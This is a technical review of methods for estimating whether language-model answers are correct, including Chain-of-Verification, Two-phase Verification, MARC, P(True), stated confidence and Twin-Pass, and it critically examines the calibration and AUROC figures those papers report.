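Suppose two questions each have one correct and one wrong candidate answer. The correct answer scores 0.30 and the wrong one 0.20 on the first question, and 0.95 and 0.90 on the second. A program that picks the higher score gets both questions right. But a user who sees only one answer to each question and accepts anything above 0.80 would reject the correct answer to the first question if shown it, and accept the wrong answer to the second. The AUROC across all four answers is only 0.75.

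The estimates can also be harder to obtain for a single answer. In its question-by-question form, FUSE estimates the verifiers' accuracy from the covariance of their verdicts across dozens of answers to the same question, which can't be calculated from one answer. It can pool answers to many questions instead, but this gives the verifiers' average accuracy over the pool, which may be wrong for an unusually difficult question. The main results for both methods report how often they chose a correct answer and include neither ECE nor AUROC. A user would have to test either score on marked answers to many different questions before using it to decide whether to trust a single answer.

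## Experiments that question the answer's own claims

A rule for combining checks can only use the evidence the checks provide. The easiest evidence to get comes from asking the model about the claims in its own answer.

### Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for correcting answers, not scoring them. The model drafts an answer, writes verification questions about the draft, answers those questions, and then rewrites the draft based on its answers. In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton. When asked where she was born, the model answers "Chicago", and the final list leaves her out.

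The third step works best when the draft is left out of the prompt. A language model generates each word based on all the text before it, so a false claim in the prompt makes the same claim more likely in the reply. If the prompt includes the draft and the model repeats a claim from it, the model may only be copying, in which case the agreement isn't evidence that the claim is true.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this on Llama 65B by varying what was in the prompt. In the joint version, the model wrote the questions and answers in one go, with the draft in the prompt. In the two-step version, it answered all the questions together without the draft. In the factored version, it answered each question in a separate prompt. A further version added an explicit comparison of each reply with the draft. The table gives the percentage of correct items in the final text.

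| Version | Lists of people by birthplace | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17 | 12 | 56 |
| Joint | 29 | 15 | 61 |
| Two-step | 36 | 21 | not tested |
| Factored | 32 | 22 | 64 |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | not tested | not tested | 71 |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks. Answering the questions separately made less difference, and on the first task it did slightly worse than answering them together.

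The method works because models often make errors in a long answer that they don't make when asked about the same fact alone. Only about 17% of the names in the birthplace lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. For the other 30%, the check compares the draft with a wrong answer.

The check also removed correct names. In the two-step version, the average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the number of correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. If we ignore any names added in the rewriting and treat each deletion as a flag, the check flagged about 77% of the wrong names and 36% of the correct ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of correct names relatively small, but a user who wanted to keep good answers might disagree.

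The wording of the questions also matters. On the Wikipedia lists, the factored version produced 22% correct items with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. The researchers found that ChatGPT tended to agree with a fact in a yes/no question whether it was right or wrong. For the coke answer, "How much ash does coke contain?" is therefore a better question than "Is coke almost pure carbon?"

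### Two-phase Verification

In *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*, Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024) turned the procedure into a score. They argued that models often make up medical facts with high confidence, so repeated answers can agree even when they are false. Their method, Two-phase Verification, checks the explanation for inconsistencies instead.

1. The model answers the question and explains the answer step by step.
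2. It writes one verification question for each step. One explanation in the paper calls ringed sideroblasts, immature red blood cells with a ring of iron around the nucleus, a characteristic feature of iron overload. The verification question asks which condition they typically indicate.
3. The model answers the question without seeing the explanation. A good reply here would be "sideroblastic anaemia".
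4. It answers the same question again with the original statement in view. This time it may well say "iron overload".
5. A smaller language model, DeBERTa, tests whether each reply *entails* the other, meaning that if one is true the other must be too. If entailment fails in either direction, the statement counts as inconsistent.
6. The uncertainty score is the number of inconsistent statements divided by the number of statements in the explanation. Two inconsistent statements out of five give 0.4.

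Chain-of-Verification compares the independent reply directly with the original statement. Wu and colleagues found this comparison unreliable because the reply and the statement often differ in detail or scope, and the model may mistake a difference in phrasing for a contradiction. Asking the same question twice produces replies that are easier to compare.

The extra answer can also let a false statement pass the check. If the model answers "sideroblastic anaemia" both times despite the false statement, the replies agree, and the program counts the statement as consistent. The method measures whether seeing the statement changes the reply, which isn't quite the same as whether the reply supports the statement.

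Wu and colleagues tested it with two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model. PubMedQA has yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, while MedQA and MedMCQA have medical exam questions. Length-normalised entropy measures uncertainty using token probabilities. These are the AUROC figures for four of the seven methods.

| Questions and model size | Semantic entropy | Length-normalised entropy | Chain-of-Verification | Two-phase |
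|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, 7B | 0.632 | 0.603 | 0.687 | 0.613 |
| MedQA, 7B | 0.515 | 0.522 | 0.486 | 0.555 |
| MedMCQA, 7B | 0.468 | 0.601 | 0.551 | 0.530 |
| PubMedQA, 13B | 0.569 | 0.450 | 0.535 | 0.591 |
| MedQA, 13B | 0.490 | 0.508 | 0.541 | 0.646 |
| MedMCQA, 13B | 0.525 | 0.593 | 0.603 | 0.579 |
| Overall average | 0.533 | 0.546 | 0.567 | 0.586 |

Two-phase Verification had the highest average, 0.586, which is only a little better than guessing. It scored highest in three of the six comparisons, including both on MedQA. With the smaller model, its average was slightly below those of Chain-of-Verification and length-normalised entropy.

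The smaller model got only 30% of the MedQA questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses with poor explanations, which no check of the explanation could be expected to score highly. Part of the weakness may therefore lie in the model being tested. Even so, asking the questions did better than asking the model whether each step was true, which had an overall AUROC of 0.526.

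### MARC

*Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (Martinez, 2026) builds Two-phase Verification into a larger system, MARC, and measures calibration as well as AUROC. MARC uses four prompts to make one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer as a specialist in respiratory medicine, cardiology, neurology or gastroenterology. Each "specialist" chooses one of four options, explains the choice and states a confidence between 0 and 1. The model then writes four verification questions about each explanation and answers them twice, first without the explanation and then with it.

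score = stated confidence × (1 − share of inconsistent pairs)

If a specialist states 0.9 and one of the four pairs is inconsistent, the score is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. Two inconsistent pairs give 0.45, and four give 0.

To choose an answer, the program adds up the scores of the specialists behind each option and picks the option with the highest total. If all four agree, the reported confidence is the highest of their scores. Otherwise it is

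confidence = vote share × average score + (1 − vote share) × lowest score

where the scores are those of the specialists who chose the winning option. Suppose three specialists choose option B with scores of 0.9, 0.675 and 0.45, and the fourth chooses C with 0.9. B wins by 2.025 to 0.9, and its confidence is 0.75 × 0.675 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.62.

Martinez changed Two-phase Verification in two ways that probably weakened it. The prompt for the "independent" answers hides the explanation but still includes the original examination question, so whatever misled the model the first time can mislead it again. MARC also replaces the entailment test with a count of shared words. It ignores common words such as "the", divides the number of words that both replies contain by the number of different words in the two together, and accepts the pair if the result is above 0.4. (A second rule accepts pairs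 with an overlap above 0.6 among the longer words.)

By this test, "raises potassium levels" and "lowers potassium levels" are consistent because they share two of four words. "Sideroblastic anaemia" and "They point to sideroblastic anaemia, a disorder of haem synthesis" are inconsistent because they share only two of six.

The test questions were also unusual. Martinez ran the four specialists on MedQA and MedMCQA and collected questions on which at least two of them gave different answers. The search stopped at 220 such questions and 60 on which all four agreed. From these, Martinez drew sets of 100 and 250 questions for each benchmark, starting with the most disputed. The paper calls them high-disagreement sets, although a 250-question set must include at least 30 questions on which the specialists agreed. The paper warns readers not to apply the results to the full benchmarks.

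The main experiment compared four configurations on 250 MedQA questions.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 54.4% | 0.899 | 0.355 | 0.574 |
| One specialist with verification | 54.4% | 0.424 | 0.178 | 0.556 |
| Four specialists | 57.2% | 0.905 | 0.336 | 0.587 |
| Four specialists with verification | 59.2% | 0.569 | 0.091 | 0.630 |

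### A general lowering of confidence

With one specialist, verification with four extra questions halved the ECE but didn't help separate wrong answers from right ones. The AUROC fell from 0.574 to 0.556, but the 95% interval for the second figure runs from 0.486 to 0.626, so the fall may be due to chance.

Most of the calibration gain seems to come from lowering confidence overall. The first specialist's ECE of 0.355 equals its average confidence minus its accuracy (0.899 − 0.544), so its errors were almost entirely overconfidence and nearly any reduction would have helped. MARC's formula multiplies the stated confidence by a number no greater than 1, so it cannot raise confidence, whereas a Bayesian rule would do so when a useful check passes.

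In fact, the formula reduced it too far. The average went from 36 points above the accuracy to 12 points below it.

Multiplying every stated confidence by 0.605 would have made the average equal the accuracy with much less computation. The AUROC would have stayed at 0.574 because the order of the answers wouldn't change. Stated confidences between 0.67 and 0.99 would all have fallen between 0.4 and 0.6, one of the five groups Martinez used to calculate ECE. If nearly all the stated confidences were between 0.67 and 0.99, as their average of 0.90 suggests, the ECE would have been close to zero.

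Someone has to mark some answers to find the factor of 0.605, and Martinez excluded corrections of this kind because the aim was to manage without marked answers. Verification doesn't need them, but this is an advantage only if the amount by which it lowers confidence depends on how often the model is wrong. The results for one specialist with verification suggest that the amount doesn't depend on the model's error rate.

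| Test set | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 100 questions | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.185 | 0.678 |
| MedQA, 250 questions | 54.4% | 0.424 | 0.178 | 0.556 |
| MedMCQA, 100 questions | 45.0% | 0.440 | 0.323 | 0.437 |
| MedMCQA, 250 questions | 42.8% | 0.460 | 0.271 | 0.503 |

The average confidence was slightly higher on the sets where the model did worse. In the full system, it stayed between 0.548 and 0.569 on all four sets, while accuracy ranged from 44.0% to 59.2%. MARC therefore looks well calibrated partly because its confidence averages about 0.55 and the model happened to be right about half the time. If its confidence also averaged 0.55 for a model that was right 90% of the time, the ECE would be at least 0.35. A stronger model would presumably contradict itself less often, but Martinez tested only one model.

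Results on the larger MedMCQA set were even less encouraging. The average confidence of 0.460 was close to the accuracy of 42.8%, but the ECE was 0.271 because individual scores were much too high for some answers and much too low for others. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.46 would have lowered the ECE to 0.03, so the differences in confidence that verification introduced between answers made calibration worse.

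Martinez offers a similar explanation for the flat AUROC. Inconsistency is an imperfect sign of error, so verification leaves a wrong answer's score high if its explanation is coherent and lowers a correct answer's score if its explanation is inconsistent. The average score hardly changed with accuracy across the four sets, so the paper overstates the effect when it describes verification as compressing scores towards the model's actual accuracy.

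AUROC rose from 0.537 to 0.678 on the smaller MedQA set but fell on the other three sets, including the larger MedQA set. The rise is therefore weak evidence that verification by itself ranks answers better.

The full system did rank answers somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.630 on the larger MedQA set. Martinez attributes this to the four specialists, but they added only 0.013 without verification, and adding verification to them contributed another 0.043. The confidence formula may be one reason the specialists added so little on their own. When they all state 0.9, the formula returns 0.9 whether they all agree or split two, one and one. Disagreement can affect the estimate only when the scores differ, and verification spreads them out.

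If that is what happened, the share of votes for the winning option might have been an equally good confidence score. Martinez didn't test this or compare MARC with repeated answers to the same question. The AUROC intervals for the simplest and fullest systems also overlap (0.533 to 0.616 and 0.561 to 0.699). The full system needed about 16 times as many model calls as the simplest, and took 833 minutes instead of 116 on the 250 questions.

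The paper's headline figure, a 49% to 74% reduction in ECE, also needs some caution. Both MedMCQA baselines are 0.469, but their 95% intervals have upper limits of 0.443 and 0.439, so either the estimates or the intervals are evidently wrong. The MedQA reductions don't have this problem.

### Asking about single facts

*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) presents ConFactCheck, a method that asks about smaller pieces of text. A tagging program picks out names, dates and numbers in each sentence, and a small model writes a question whose intended answer is the tagged fact. The language model answers these questions, and GPT-4.1-mini judges whether each reply matches the original fact.

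The program then runs a second test on the facts that match. It looks at the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at the point where the model gave its reply. If a statistical test can't distinguish them from five equal probabilities, no token was clearly the most likely, and the program flags the fact too. The sentence's score is the share of its facts that the program has flagged.

Gupta and colleagues tested ConFactCheck on three sets of general-knowledge questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector catches more hallucinations with fewer false alarms. ConFactCheck scored between 0.66 and 0.84. It came first in three of the six comparisons, tied for first in one and came second in two. Its closest rival, a version of the repeated-answer method SelfCheckGPT, used 20 samples per question, while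 ConFactCheck used an average of 3.8 model calls, so with Llama it took 9.5 seconds per question instead of 13.4. SelfCheckGPT did better on sentences from biographies, with scores of 0.92 and 0.90 against 0.86 and 0.85.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because random flagging would get a precision-recall area equal to the share of answers that are hallucinated, not 0.5. Gupta and colleagues report that share for three Phi-3 models, and it ranged from 46% to 69%. ConFactCheck scored 0.04 to 0.17 above this baseline. With the smallest Phi-3 model on one question set, it barely beat chance, scoring 0.69 when 65% of the answers were hallucinated.

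ConFactCheck's scores depended surprisingly little on which facts it checked. When the program picked words at random instead of names and numbers, every score stayed within 0.02 of the original. The probability test mattered more, at least with Llama, where it raised the score on one question set from 0.56 to 0.66, so part of ConFactCheck's success comes from token probabilities.

The method in *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) combines questions about claims with repeated answers. It addresses the problem that a model can get one fact wrong and then invent a story to fit it. In the paper's example, a model gives a historical figure the wrong profession and writes a biography to match. Several sampled biographies agree with each other, so comparing them would miss the error. The program exposes it by asking about the profession alone, because the replies to that question vary.

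Fan and colleagues took five long answers on each topic and counted how many supported each claim. They then adjusted that count by how much the model's replies to separate questions contradicted the text so far. Across six models, the adjustment raised the average AUROC for individual claims from 0.833 to 0.864 on biographies and from 0.723 to 0.740 on a mixed set that included science topics. The questions evidently improve on repetition alone, but only slightly. The mixed set is the closest example here of a technical test outside medicine, but its topics have their own Wikipedia articles, and models tend to know such topics well.

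### Questions that miss the decisive claim

All these methods depend on asking about the claim that makes the answer wrong. In the coke example, that is the claim that coke is almost pure carbon. If the program asked only about the heat of carbon, the weight of a short ton and the multiplication, the answer of 28.0 would pass every check and keep its full score.

MARC's limit of four questions makes such omissions likely in long explanations. If an explanation has eight claims and the program effectively picks four at random, it has a 50% chance of missing any particular one. The same problem arises in mathematics, where *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) adapts Chain-of-Verification by asking two to four questions about steps in a solution. A long proof may have dozens of steps, and one wrong step invalidates it.

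Verification questions test the claims in an explanation, so even a longer list of questions can miss an error caused by an omitted fact. For example, the explanation for a drug recommendation might describe the drug's effects correctly but never mention that the patient has kidney failure. Every claim in it could be true even if the recommendation is wrong for that patient.

Even when a question covers the right subject, it can leave out the context that made the claim true. Wu and colleagues point out that sentences taken from an explanation often contain pronouns or refer back to earlier sentences. In an invented example from Gupta and colleagues, the answer correctly names Argentina as the winner of the 2022 World Cup. To check the year, the program asks when Argentina won the World Cup, and the model lists 1978, 1986 and 2022. All three years are right, but the program flags "2022" because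 it doesn't match the list.

The scoring rules also give a decisive claim no more weight than a passing remark. Multiplying the probabilities of claims has the same weakness. ConFactCheck flagged a correct answer about the Eisenhower Executive Office Building in Washington because the model had added the wrong construction date, 1952 instead of 1871 to 1888. In MARC, one inconsistent pair lowers the score by a quarter, whichever claim it concerns.

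### False beliefs that survive the questions

Hiding the draft removes errors that come from the draft, but not errors that the model makes in any context. If a model has wrongly learned that ringed sideroblasts indicate iron overload, it will probably say so in the explanation, in the independent reply and when shown the statement. If all three replies agree, the statement gets an uncertainty score of zero.

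Verification can make an answer worse as well as miss errors. Adding it to MARC's four specialists reduced accuracy on both MedMCQA sets, from 52.0% to 50.0% on one and from 46.8% to 44.0% on the other. Martinez suggests that coherent but false explanations earned high scores and outweighed correct majorities. These questions mostly test recall of narrow facts, so a small model has little chance of detecting its own mistakes. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they are in the expected direction.

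Using another model to answer the questions doesn't reliably help. When Gupta and colleagues had Qwen check Llama's answers, the scores on two question sets were 0.71 and 0.63, compared with 0.73 and 0.66 when Llama checked its own. Llama's checks of Qwen's answers were about as good as Qwen's own. The shared errors described in the previous section could explain this, but so could a less capable checker.

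Models may learn some false beliefs during training. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied six open models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. A model can reach the right answer through reasoning that contains false statements, and the reward then reinforces those statements too. In multiple-choice tests, the models' recall of such statements rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false statements that had received no reward. The models retained statements they had retracted later in their reasoning almost as well as the rest. The effect is modest, and Atmakuru and Goyal didn't test verification questions, but it shows how a model could come to repeat an error it first made in passing.

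Training a model to question itself doesn't remove these errors either. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) taught models to answer a general-knowledge question, then a related verification question, then the original question again. If its two answers to the original question conflicted, the model declined to reply. With one version of the training, Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers fell from 22.0% of questions to 9.7%, while its correct answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%. But the training set included only correct answers that had passed the check and wrong answers that had failed it, so it contained no examples of wrong answers that had passed.

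The most direct remedy is to answer the verification questions from an outside source. Wu and colleagues tried adding passages from Wikipedia, but the search often returned material with little relevance to the medical questions. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026), which concerns financial questions, includes a comparison method in which the model answers each verification question from supplied evidence, still without seeing the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that searches for more documents when its confidence in a reply is low and flags any claim that it can't verify. Outside documents can expose a model's false belief, provided that the search finds the right passage and the model follows it instead of its own memory.

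## Experiments that have a model grade the finished answer

Verification questions test an answer one claim at a time, and a program can easily leave out the claim that matters. A grader reads the whole answer and returns a single verdict or score, so nobody has to choose which claims to ask about. Using the model that wrote the answer as the grader takes the fewest resources.

### Asking the model how sure it is

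Researchers can ask a model to grade its answer in two simple ways. For *verbalised confidence*, they ask it to give its confidence as a percentage along with the answer. For the *probability-of-truth check*, or P(True), they use a second prompt containing the question and the proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to (A).

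Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on tasks including trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming. Larger models judged their own answers better in almost every case, and answers that the largest model scored above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than its answers overall. The researchers suggested that models' ability to judge answers was improving faster than their ability to write them.

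In Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, P(True) was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt and usually stayed close to 0.5. Adding examples with known verdicts mainly improved calibration and did much less for AUROC. Performance on short answers rose when the prompt also showed the model five of its own answers to the same question, although this gives the model evidence of how often it repeats an answer. The extra answers helped less with long answers such as computer programs.

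### Confidence that hardly varies

The models of 2022 had mostly been trained only to predict text, but newer ones go through much more training, and several recent studies have tested how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on five kinds of general and reasoning questions and on a new test called LifeEval. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

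In LifeEval, a model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability. With a one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, when the real figure was 9.6%. Five models marketed for reasoning had an average expected calibration error of 0.037, against 0.150 for six ordinary chat models, though both groups guessed ages about equally well. The reasoning models' confidence also followed difficulty much more closely, while Claude Haiku 3 stated nearly the same confidence for every margin.

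This is encouraging, but the task is hard. For example, the LifeEval question about coke contains no clue that the model's shortcut is wrong.

*ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Its main measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and always states 25%.

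Some of the five models in that last comparison may have been reasonably calibrated but had little ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly and always states 70% has perfect calibration, but its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This can't explain Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367, because always stating 50% would have given it 0.25. The good scores also call for some caution, because a quarter of the questions had answers that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model can score well by recognising those questions, which is easier than spotting its own mistake on an ordinary one.

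Results are worse on tables of data, which matter more in finance and engineering. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) found that GPT-4o answered 76.2% of questions about Wikipedia tables correctly but stated an average confidence of 99.5%. Its AUROC was 0.522, so its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an AUROC of 0.812 on the same questions. Voss also compared stated confidence with P(True) on TableBench, a harder set.

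| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence: ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | P(True): ECE | P(True): AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.1% | 0.594 | 0.723 | 0.591 | 0.768 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.7% | 0.640 | 0.747 | 0.633 | 0.699 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.1% | 0.316 | 0.756 | 0.179 | 0.423 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.0% | 0.586 | 0.697 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.6% | 0.607 | 0.675 | 0.506 | 0.623 |

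Gemini's P(True) has the lowest ECE in the table, so someone who looked only at calibration would pick it. But it also has the lowest AUROC, and it is the only score that tends to rank wrong answers above right ones.

Voss also tried to correct Llama's stated confidence on the Wikipedia tables with marked answers. Standard recalibration methods cut the ECE from 0.315 to below 0.05 but left the AUROC at 0.518. The AUROC rose to 0.619 when a regression also used table size and question complexity, so Llama's stated confidence evidently didn't reflect either of them well.

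P(True) can work much better than this. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) used five small open models to compare it with the average token probability of the chosen answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, P(True) raised the AUROC of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions about popular misconceptions, it raised the same model's AUROC only from 0.593 to 0.667, and lowered that of the much smaller TinyLlama from 0.562 to 0.363. Rewording the grading prompt raised another Qwen model's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620.

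The difference between the two sets makes sense if a model that has learned a misconception repeats it when grading. But the large gain on ARC-Challenge may not carry over to normal use. A program chose the option whose wording each model assigned the highest probability per token, instead of having the model write an answer, and Qwen seems to have got over a third of the questions wrong this way. P(True) may have caught some errors that Qwen would not have made if it had written its own answers.

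### Why training fixes calibration first

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately, usually by rewarding it when the stated figure is close to the outcome. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, first tested three open reasoning models on mathematics questions and found that they stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers. The figures clustered at a few high values, whether the answers were right or wrong. Training one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with such a reward lowered its ECE but didn't raise its AUROC.

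Their explanation is that the training can only reward figures that the model actually states. For each possible figure, the size of the adjustment is

adjustment = probability of stating the figure × (its expected reward − the average reward)

A model that almost never outputs a confidence of 0.2 therefore learns almost nothing about when 0.2 would be right. It can still lower its ECE by shifting from one common high confidence value to another. After training, Qwen's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics questions than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

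Wang and colleagues got around this by first teaching the model to use the whole scale. They sampled 50 answers to each training question and gave each answer a target confidence:

target = 0.5 × share of the 50 answers that are correct + 0.5 × (1 if this answer is correct, 0 if not)

If 30 of the 50 answers are correct, the correct ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The model then trained on equal numbers of answers at each target. Adding this stage improved both calibration and AUROC with all five reward methods tested. This training requires many questions with known answers and access to the model's weights, so a user of a commercial service can't do it.

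A model's internal activity may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pattern in this activity that tracks accuracy well. That pattern is almost unrelated to the one that drives stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. Reading the accuracy pattern requires access to the model's weights.

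Long reasoning makes it harder to estimate whether an answer is correct. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), a benchmark covering high-stakes subjects, found that asking models directly for their confidence worked poorly on long-form reasoning. Among the best estimators, some did better on AUROC and others on ECE.

### Twin-Pass in telecommunications

In *Enhancing Confidence Estimation in Telco LLMs via Twin-Pass CoT-Ensembling*, Saenko, Gajjar and colleagues (2026) tested asking for the grade several times in a separate prompt, using multiple-choice questions about mobile networks. They used Google's open Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The questions came from three benchmarks: TeleQnA, which covers telecommunications standards and research; ORANBench, which covers specifications for O-RAN, an open design for radio networks;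 and srsRANBench, which covers an open-source 5G program.

In the baseline, the model gives its reasoning, its answer and a confidence from 1 to 5 in one reply. In Twin-Pass, the same model receives the question, answer and reasoning in a second prompt, with instructions to list one or two key assumptions, check whether they lead to the answer, and rate its confidence on the same scale. The program runs this prompt several times and averages the ratings.

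In the second pass, which Saenko and colleagues call "blind", the model sees its original reasoning but not the answer key. The better versions of Chain-of-Verification hide that reasoning. As with any repeated check, averaging the ratings removes only their random variation.

| Benchmark | Model size | Questions | Accuracy | Baseline ECE | Twin-Pass ECE | Reported cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
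| TeleQnA | 4B | 1,000 | 68.5% | 0.400 | 0.108 | 73.0% |
| TeleQnA | 12B | 10,000 | 68.5% | 0.314 | 0.244 | 22.2% |
| TeleQnA | 27B | 1,000 | 74.3% | 0.255 | 0.172 | 32.5% |
| ORANBench | 4B | 150 | 69.3% | 0.800 | 0.093 | 88.4% |
| ORANBench | 12B | 1,500 | 67.7% | 0.318 | 0.249 | 21.6% |
| ORANBench | 27B | 150 | 74.7% | 0.252 | 0.208 | 17.3% |
| srsRANBench | 4B | 150 | 85.3% | 0.147 | 0.108 | 26.5% |
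| srsRANBench | 12B | 1,502 | 80.4% | 0.191 | 0.107 | 43.9% |
| srsRANBench | 27B | 150 | 75.3% | 0.243 | 0.168 | 31.0% |

The "up to 88%" cut in ECE reported in the abstract comes from the smallest model on 150 questions, and it depends on a baseline ECE of 0.800 that can't be right.

Saenko and colleagues report that the baseline rated essentially all answers 4 or 5. If a rating of 5 means a confidence of 1.0 and every answer gets a 5, the ECE is simply one minus the accuracy. Seven of the nine baseline figures match that to within 0.005. For the 4B model on ORANBench, it would be 0.307. The highest ECE possible with only 4s and 5s would occur if all the wrong answers got a 5 and all the correct ones got a 4, or 0.8:

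0.307 × 1.0 + 0.693 × 0.2 = 0.45

So 0.800 is far out of reach. With a baseline of 0.307, the cut would be about 70%.

The same model's TeleQnA baseline of 0.400 is possible but very unlikely, because it would require answers rated 4 to be right at least 96% of the time and answers rated 5 to be right less than half the time. Without these two rows, the reported cuts in calibration error range from 17% to 44%. Those are real improvements, but using the model's overall accuracy as the estimate for every answer would give even better calibration.

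Saenko and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure how well Twin-Pass separates right answers from wrong ones. They do report how often answers with different average ratings were correct.

| Average rating | Recommended action | 12B accuracy | 27B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 to 5.0 | Accept automatically | 73% | 78% |
| 4.0 to 4.5 | Consider searching documents | 65% | 71% |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | Search documents | 59% | 66% |
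| Below 3.0 | Discard or flag | 44% or less | 60% or less |

Lower-rated answers are less often correct, so the ratings are slightly informative. Across the three benchmarks, the 12B model was right 70% of the time overall and the 27B model 74%. Accepting only top-tier answers therefore raises accuracy by three or four percentage points, and about a quarter of the accepted answers are still wrong. A top rating has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If we treat the tiers as four grades, the AUROC can't be above about 0.6 for any division of answers among them that fits the overall accuracy. Using finer differences within a tier might raise it slightly.

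Saenko and colleagues suggest that top-tier answers can skip human review. An error rate of 22% to 27% is far too high for the uses they have in mind, such as changing the settings of a live network.

The 4B model also graded the 12B model's answers. The answers it put in its top tier were right about 73% of the time, the same as when the 12B model graded itself. Using the smaller model as the grader could save money, but its grades are no more informative than the 12B model's own.

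One of their examples shows how a grader can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Asked what CSAT stands for, the model invented "Coexistence Support for Access Technologies" and rated its confidence 5. The grading runs gave the answer an average of only 1.66. According to the critique, CSAT means customer satisfaction, and cellular networks have no technical concept with this abbreviation. In fact, it also stands for carrier sense adaptive transmission, a method cellular networks use to share unlicensed frequencies with Wi-Fi, so the same critique would presumably have rejected the correct answer.

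### VERDI: finding contradictions in a judge's reasoning

Grading is easier when the grader is given the evidence. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) studies judges that receive a document and a text another model wrote about it, and check whether the document supports the text. The researchers work at Indeed, a job-search company, where a typical task is to compare a generated description of a candidate with the candidate's résumé.

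VERDI splits the judge's task into sub-checks within a single model call. The judge lists the claims, looks for evidence on each, labels each, and then gives a verdict on the whole text. If any claim is fabricated, the verdict is no. A program then calculates three signals from this written analysis.

- Step-verdict alignment = steps whose conclusion agrees with the verdict ÷ steps that reach a conclusion
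- Claim-level margin = claims on the majority side ÷ all claims
- Evidence grounding = length of the quotations found in the document ÷ length of all quotations

The program treats a quotation as found if at least 80% of it overlaps with the document. It also counts the words in the analysis, the hedging words such as "however", the negations and the quotations. A logistic regression trained on marked verdicts turns these seven numbers into a probability.

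VERDI estimates whether the *judge* is right. If it gives a verdict 0.9, the estimated probability that the text is supported is 0.9 when the verdict is "supported" and 0.1 when it is "unsupported". Either estimate depends on the document that someone supplied. For the coke answer, a user would first have to find the relevant page of the energy handbook.

Qi and colleagues designed the signals to catch judges that contradict themselves, but the first signal, alignment, can also give a low score to a judge whose reasoning is consistent. In their example, the judge verifies two claims about a candidate, finds no evidence for a third, and correctly answers no. They give the alignment as 2/3, but by their formula it is 1/3, because only one of the three steps agrees with the verdict. A judge that logically rejected a text with nine true claims and one invented one would get 0.1. The regression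 may be able to compensate using the other numbers.

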